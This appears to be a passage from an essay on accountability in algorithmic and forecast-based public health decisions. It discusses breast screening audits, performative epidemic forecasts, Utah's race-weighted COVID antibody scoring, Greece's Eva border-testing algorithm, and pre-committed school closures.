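Logs can also make it easier to scapegoat a reviewer, since they show exactly when she ignored a warning. They are fairer if they also show her caseload that day and whether she had asked for more time. Spatola warns that agencies may measure speed and productivity while ignoring a gradual loss of vigilance, and a log that records only her output would make that more likely.

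Audits find errors that individual reviewers can't see, if the auditor is willing to question the rule. In England, Public Health England both developed the specifications for screening units and checked whether the units met them, so its inspectors had little reason to ask whether a specification was wrong. NHS England's *Independent Review of Adult Screening Programmes in England* (2019) recommended publishing the inspectors' reports on local services and giving them to the health regulator. An auditor should also look for people the system has left out. When Scotland checked its records after the English announcement, it found that delays had caused 1,762 women to miss their final invitation.

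An appeal gives a flagged person a chance to have the decision corrected, if it is heard in time. The agency can also learn from appeals, but only if the person who hears them has to report repeated complaints to someone who can change the rule. Otherwise the agency could keep apologising to wrongly flagged people without ever changing the rule.

Each rule therefore needs a named owner. For a threshold, this would be an official who can explain why it was set at that level, state how many errors of each kind she expects, and change it or suspend the program. Accepting the post would mean accepting responsibility in advance, much as Champagne and Tonkens propose, but only for risks she could understand and control. An owner without the data, the staff or the power to refuse would be another moral crumple zone at a more senior level.

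The UK government (2019) accepted all 15 of the independent review's recommendations, which included clearer responsibility for making the screening programme's computer systems work together. Ownership also has to continue through reorganisations. England divided responsibility for breast screening among three national bodies in 2013, and the review later found no evidence that they shared an understanding of how the programme worked. An owner who leaves should give a named successor the reasons for the rule and a record of its known errors.

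## Whether a forecast can settle a public health policy

An official responsible for a breast screening threshold can estimate how many errors of each kind it will produce. A minister who closes schools because of an epidemic forecast may know much less about the consequences, since the forecast may not include the effects of closing schools. The closure also applies to everyone at once, so no reviewer can correct it case by case.

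### Umbrellas and rain dances

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, imagine two policy-makers. One sees clouds and must decide whether to carry an umbrella. She needs only a prediction, because she already knows that an umbrella keeps people dry and has no effect on the weather. The other faces a drought and must decide whether to pay for a rain dance. He needs to know whether rain dances cause rain, and he can't learn that from even a perfect weather forecast.

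They express this as a formula, which in words is roughly:

benefit of acting = direct benefit, given the outcome + (value of changing the outcome × how much acting changes it)

The part in brackets is zero for the umbrella, but it determines the whole value of the rain dance, which has no direct benefit.

Rationing can be an umbrella problem, as in the proposal described earlier to use predicted deaths to decide which older Americans get new hips and knees. Doctors know that the surgery helps and that recovery takes months, so they only need a prediction of whether the patient will live long enough to benefit. Between one month and a year after surgery, 4.2% of all patients died, compared with about half of the 1% whom the model rated riskiest (the paper's text gives 56% and its table 43.5%).

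A forecast of hospital admissions cannot by itself settle whether to close schools, because the decision also depends on how much closing them would reduce admissions. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 2,000 people will need hospital care next month if nothing changes. Closing schools might reduce that to 1,000 if children mostly catch the virus in class, or to 1,900 if they mostly catch it elsewhere. The forecast is the same in both cases, but the closure might be justified only in the first.

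In *Machine Learning in Public Health and the Prediction-Intervention Gap*, Grote and Buchholz set two conditions for a predictive model to guide action. It must keep predicting well when circumstances change, and people must be able to learn from it how and when to intervene. A program that warns of circulatory failure in intensive care can meet both because the equipment rarely changes and doctors know what to do when the alarm sounds. Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu cases from people's online searches, failed the first condition. When flu was heavily covered in the news in 2013, people searched for it more, and the model drastically overestimated how many were ill.

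Grote and Buchholz still defend purely predictive models for routine tasks, especially when officials already know which intervention they want. Officials can also use a model to rule out a bad policy. In one study of 250,000 emergency visits, doctors tested too many patients at low risk of a heart attack and too few at high risk. Paying doctors to test less would therefore have harmed some of the patients who most needed a test. But officials couldn't tell from the model which policy would fix both mistakes, except giving doctors the model.

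A forecast alone seldom settles even rationing decisions, because the patients at highest risk aren't always the ones a treatment helps most. If a drug cuts one patient's risk of death from 10% to 2% and another's from 20% to 14%, the first patient gains more, but a model that predicts only deaths would put the second patient first. Kleinberg and colleagues looked for a problem of this kind in their own data and found that the riskiest patients had no more treatment for joint pain than the others, which is reassuring but indirect evidence that the problem was absent.

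### Forecasts that change what they predict

People who read an epidemic forecast may stay at home, and then fewer of them fall ill than predicted. *Performative Prediction* (2023) traces this worry to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who thought any economic forecast published with authority would change the behaviour it described and so invalidate itself. In 1954, Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon answered that a forecaster could in principle allow for the reaction.

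Suppose 1,000 people will need hospital care if nobody reacts to a forecast, but fear of the forecast leads people to prevent one admission for every two it predicts. A forecast of 1,000 admissions leads to only 500 and looks badly wrong. A forecast of 667 prevents about 333 admissions, which leaves about 667, so it comes true.

This works only if people react gradually. Suppose instead that the government closes schools whenever the forecast is above 600 admissions, and that closing them cuts admissions from 1,000 to 400. Then no single number can be a correct forecast, because any forecast above 600 leads to 400 admissions and any other forecast leads to 1,000.

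The forecaster can instead give two numbers: 1,000 if schools stay open and 400 if they close. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) shows that such a forecast can be correct where a single number can't, as long as it affects the outcome only through the action taken. Epidemics don't fully meet that condition, because people also protect themselves without orders. *Estimating the effect of self-protection on transmission dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 in Germany* concludes that neither the restrictions of 2021 nor self-protection alone would have controlled the waves, though it urges great caution about the exact numbers. So the figure for open schools still depends on how many parents read it and keep their children at home.

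All this makes forecasts hard to score. Many COVID-19 models predicted exponential growth where cases grew only linearly, and *Performative paternalism* (Ortmann, 2025) cites research that attributes this largely to people's reactions to the forecasts. That may be true, but the same explanation could be used to excuse a bad model. *What Lessons can Be Learned From the Management of the COVID-19 Pandemic?* criticises modellers for typically forecasting what would happen without restrictions rather than with them, so nobody could test the warnings once restrictions began. One exception is Imperial College London's influential report of March 2020, which estimated deaths under several sets of restrictions as well as under none.

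Modellers could publish a forecast for each option before the government decides, and others could then score the forecast for the chosen option. The forecasts for the rejected options would remain untested. *Scenario Design for Infectious Disease Projections* adds that some assumptions, such as how well a new variant evades immunity, may be impossible to measure even afterwards.

Modellers may be tempted to exaggerate if their forecasts change behaviour. In *A note on the effects of epidemic forecasts on epidemic dynamics*, Record and Pershing (2020) simulated an epidemic in which people reduced their contacts as the threat grew. The peak was about 8% lower when people reacted to current infections than when they didn't react, and about 12% lower when they reacted to a forecast of the peak. If people reacted quickly enough, a forecast that was too high lowered the peak further, while one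 that was too low raised it. The simulation can't show that exaggeration does more good than harm, because Record and Pershing assumed that alarming forecasts reduce contacts and didn't count the harm people suffer by staying at home.

Some philosophers compare modellers to a doctor who warns a patient about unhealthy habits, partly to make him change them. Others reply that changing behaviour is "never a legitimate purpose for a model", because it lets scientists impose their own values while claiming only to follow the science. Ortmann thinks steering people needn't involve deceit, and that it is sometimes unavoidable and must then be justified.

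When a doctor warns a patient that he will probably live longer if he changes his habits, the warning is acceptable mainly because it is true. If a modeller who wants schools closed doubles her forecast to get that result, the minister still signs the order, but the modeller has made the decision. The minister would have formal but not effective authority, much like a reviewer who sees only a program's score.

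### How well AI forecasts outbreaks

AI forecasting seems to do best on familiar diseases with plenty of past data, where governments need it least. *Weighted ensemble learning outperforms statistical, machine-learning, and deep-learning models for varicella forecasting* tested 12 models on chickenpox in the Chinese city of Nanjing, using 2024 and 2025 as the test period. A weighted combination of models did best. Chickenpox is common and familiar, and the city had 11 years of data. Even so, the researchers call their figures for 2026 and 2027 a conditional projection, because they assume past patterns will continue. Grote and Buchholz think predicting the spread of a new, poorly understood virus is clearly beyond this kind of method.

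For COVID-19 and flu, research groups have pooled forecasts from many teams. According to *Epidemic Forecasting and Behavioral Response Estimation with a Behavior-Coupled SEIR Model* (2026), the accuracy of these forecasts varied considerably between models, places and times, and was lower for dates further ahead. The paper also cites a review of COVID-19 models that include people's changing behaviour. About two-thirds of the studies reviewed fitted their models to real data, but only a quarter compared their forecasts with what happened.

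*SL-BiLEM* (2026) argues that models based purely on past data fail when a government announces restrictions, because the old patterns no longer hold. Such a forecast therefore becomes unreliable just after the decision it was supposed to inform. The argument is sound, although stressing this weakness also helps the paper's case for its own rival method.

National health agencies mostly used simpler epidemic models during the pandemic, as Grote and Buchholz report. This may be because officials can use those models to compare policies. The models divide people into groups such as susceptible and infected, so an official can change the assumed number of contacts and see how the peak changes. The result may be wrong, but it estimates the effect of changing contacts, which a more accurate AI forecast of next month's cases would not do.

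### Two plans for the same epidemic

Suppose officials somehow have a perfect forecast, and also know exactly what each policy would do. An epidemic will kill 800 people in a region with two districts of 100,000 people each. The north is poorer and more crowded. The south has better hospitals, so a dose of a scarce drug reaches patients sooner there and saves more lives. Officials can choose between two ways of sharing out the doses:

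| | No action | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the north | 600 | 500 | 420 |
| Deaths in the south | 200 | 50 | 180 |
| Total deaths | 800 | 550 | 600 |
| Risk in the north compared with the south | 3 times | 10 times | 2.3 times |

Suppose two public health plans rely on the same correct forecast. Plan A would save 50 more lives, but Plan B would spread the risk much more evenly and do more for the people in greatest danger. Better forecasting can't settle the choice between them because the forecast is already correct.

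Officials can work out what each choice implies. Plan A prevents 100 deaths in the north and 150 in the south, while Plan B prevents 180 and 20. Plan B is better only if preventing a death in the north counts for more than about 1.6 times as much as preventing one in the south (130 ÷ 80). Some people would accept that figure because northerners already face worse odds, while others would count every life equally. Somebody has to choose the weight, just as somebody setting a screening threshold has to choose how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm.

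Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the policy-maker already knows how much each outcome is worth. That is reasonable when deciding whether to carry an umbrella, but much of the disagreement in public health is about what outcomes are worth. Grote and Buchholz make the related point that using machine learning for policy leaves policy-makers little room, because the model sets what to maximise. If an agency adopts a model that minimises total deaths, it has chosen Plan A, perhaps without discussing Plan B.

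### Points for age, sex and race

American states faced a choice like this in late 2021, when new COVID-19 treatments for high-risk patients were briefly scarce. Lytle (2022) explains that Food and Drug Administration guidance had encouraged several states to consider race or ethnicity. New York told doctors ranking patients to treat "non-white race or Hispanic/Latino ethnicity" as one risk factor among others.

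Utah used a points system to decide which COVID patients qualified for monoclonal antibodies. According to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Utah eliminates race and sex as factors in monoclonal antibody COVID treatments* (2022), a patient got half a point for each decade of age, one or two points for certain illnesses, one for being a man and two for being a person of colour. Unvaccinated patients needed 7.5 points and vaccinated patients needed 10. Anyone could work out from the published rule that being a person of colour counted as much as 40 years of age.

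Utah based the points on data showing that these groups were more likely to be hospitalised. The reason for the higher risk doesn't matter if the only aim is prediction, but many people object to ranking patients by race even if it saves lives, and others object to ignoring a known danger to people who are already worse off. The data can't resolve that dispute, and they didn't determine what Utah did. In January 2022, after a television host attacked the rule and a conservative group threatened to sue, the state dropped both race and sex, citing "legal concerns". New figures released that day showed a weaker link between sex and hospitalisation, but apparently a stronger one for race. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Minnesota removes race as factor in rationing COVID-19 antibody treatment* (2022) reports that Minnesota dropped race the same month.

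Hoffmann argues in her Petrie-Flom Center article that these simple rules were transparent and so allowed accountability through legal challenges. She is right that critics could challenge the rule because they could read it. If a state had used a learned model with thousands of inputs, the same preference might have entered through people's addresses and medical histories, without a written provision that anyone could object to.

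But the courts provided much less accountability than this suggests. Three white men challenged the New York guidance. In *Roberts v. Bassett; Jacobson v. Bassett* (2022), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit held that none of them had standing, meaning a real enough injury to sue over. No doctor had refused or delayed their treatment. To suffer that harm, they would have had to catch COVID-19 during a shortage, seek treatment in time, and find a doctor who followed the guidance and turned them away because of their race. The judges stressed that they had not considered whether the guidance was lawful. The U.S. Supreme Court (2023) declined to hear the case, although one justice, in a statement, called the use of race as a proxy for health risk an issue "of ongoing importance".

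A patient whom a doctor had turned away would have had a stronger case, but two of the three drugs had to be taken within five days of the first symptoms, and few courts could rule that fast. Utah changed its rule because of the threat of a lawsuit but didn't release the new scoring criteria, so the public knew less than before about how the state ranked patients.

### Greece's border tests

Greece kept predictions and policy choices fairly separate when it used an algorithm to choose which arriving travellers to test for COVID-19. Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues describe the system, called Eva, in *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning*. It was used at all 40 of the country's entry points from August to November 2020. In the busiest months, Greece could test only about a sixth of arriving households, and roughly two travellers in 1,000 were infected.

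Travellers filled in a form at least a day before arrival. Eva grouped them by country, region, age and gender, and used recent test results to estimate the infection rate in each group. It gave most tests to the groups that seemed riskiest, and some to groups with too little data. Testing only the riskiest groups would have left no recent results for the others, so Eva could have missed a sudden rise in infections among them. Travellers selected for a test isolated for a day or two while they waited for the result.

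Bastani and colleagues estimate that in the peak season, Eva found 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as random testing would have, and 1.25 to 1.45 times as many as testing based on each country's published cases, deaths or positive tests. In October, when fewer people arrived and Greece could test about a third of them, the ratio to random testing fell to 1.36. Scimex's *We could improve COVID-19 border control with machine learning* (2021) gives the same main figures for the version published in *Nature*.

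These figures come from reweighting Eva's test results, not from a trial, and the people who built the system did the analysis. But random testing was a sensible comparison, since it was Greece's original plan. *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems* (2025) argues that adopting a predictive system is itself a policy change, which an agency should compare with how it would otherwise make decisions.

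Officials decided how many tests each entry point could carry out but did not approve individual tests. An expert committee allowed laboratories to pool up to five samples. Lawyers, epidemiologists and policy-makers helped decide what the form could ask, and the designers left out occupation because they considered it too intrusive.

Officials also decided which countries to "grey-list", meaning travellers from those countries needed a negative test before arriving. Eva suggested candidates, the government's COVID-19 taskforce discussed them, and the prime minister's office gave final approval. Grey-listing reduced non-essential travel from a country by about 39%, so it could hurt hotels as well as prevent infections.

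This division quite closely follows the difference between umbrellas and rain dances. Testing a traveller doesn't affect whether he arrived infected, so Eva only had to predict who was infected. To grey-list a country sensibly, officials had to estimate how the rule would change who travelled, and then weigh infections against lost visitors. Bastani and colleagues say that a formula could in theory have set the cut-off, but that officials found it hard to state their preferences and wanted to keep some flexibility. Setting the cut-off themselves let officials consider facts that Eva lacked, and it also meant that nobody had to say publicly how many lost visitors one prevented infection was worth.

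### Acting before the debate is over

Officials could take their time over grey-listing only while infections were rising slowly. If infections double every four days, they more than triple during a week of debate. Some people therefore think a government should commit in advance to act once a forecast passes a set level, without waiting for anyone's approval at the time.

Officials sometimes wait too long. Record and Pershing note that many places were slow to act on early warnings of a COVID-19 pandemic, and that Britain and the United States took significant national action only after Imperial College projected enormous numbers of deaths and the virus had clearly spread. In September 2020, Britain's scientific advisers told the government to consider a short lockdown immediately, but England's second national lockdown didn't begin until more than six weeks later. The delay shows how long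 a government can take when nothing forces it to decide, though it doesn't prove that ministers ignored the evidence, since they also had to weigh harms that the advisers' forecasts left out.

Governments have also acted quickly on a forecast that turned out wrong. In 1976, after an outbreak of swine flu among soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, the US government set out to vaccinate the whole population. More than 40 million people received the vaccine, but the pandemic never came. Officials suspended the programme that December, after some recipients developed a rare paralysing illness.

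Suppose a forecasting system warns of ten epidemic waves, and seven of them occur. In each real wave, closing schools at once prevents 700 deaths, while closing them after two weeks of checking prevents 300. Each closure lasts eight weeks unless somebody ends it early.

| | Deaths prevented | Weeks of needless closure |
|---|---|---|
| Check for two weeks, then decide | 2,100 | 0 |
| Close at once for eight weeks | 4,900 | 24 |
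| Close at once, reconsider after two weeks | 4,900 | 6 |

If humans can suspend a closure, acting on the forecast before checking it saves 2,800 more lives than checking first, but causes six weeks of needless closure. Humans still have final authority, but they use it after the closure starts. This is a strong argument for committing in advance if two weeks are enough to recognise a false warning.

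Officials who close schools because of a forecast may not be able to tell later whether it was right, because the closure itself affects the number of cases. If cases fall, either the closure worked or the forecast was wrong. Officials could look first at cases reported in the first week after the closure, since symptoms and test results take days to appear and these people caught the virus before schools closed. If the forecast for that week was far too high, the closure can't be the reason, though people's own caution might be.

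The commitment's trigger should also be the forecast for what happens if the government does nothing. A model that assumes schools will close will predict fewer admissions, which could lead the government to cancel the closure. *An epidemic model for SARS-CoV-2 with self-adaptive containment measures* found that a model in which restrictions respond to the epidemic tracked past data much more precisely than one with fixed restrictions. Forecasters may therefore be able to allow for a government's reactions, and a published trigger should make that easier.

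Under an expiry date, the restriction ends unless somebody renews it, so the people who want to keep schools closed have to make their case again. This protects well against measures that continue out of habit, but a divided parliament could let a necessary closure lapse at the peak of a wave. A power to suspend can end a mistaken closure within a day, but if nobody uses it, the closure continues. The power can also bring back the original delay, because a minister who never believed the forecast could suspend the measure on its first morning.

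A government could combine all three. A forecast would start the closure, a minister could suspend it only by publishing evidence that the forecast had left out, and parliament would have to vote to extend it beyond, say, four weeks. The condition on suspension resembles Meehl's broken-leg exception, in which someone overrides a formula because of a fact it couldn't take into account. If parliament approved the trigger beforehand, the public would have a say without a debate during the emergency.

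How far a government commits in advance to acting on a forecast should depend on the measure. The benefits of calling in extra nurses or ordering more tests are well understood, and a false warning wastes some money. Greece had in effect made such a commitment with Eva, which allocated tests every day under rules that officials had already accepted. An automatic school closure is harder to justify, because officials know less about what it will achieve and can't give children back the lessons they missed. For school closures, a government might commit only to decide within 48 hours and to publish its reasons if it does nothing. A reluctant minister could still refuse, but she would have to explain why in time for parliament to overrule her.
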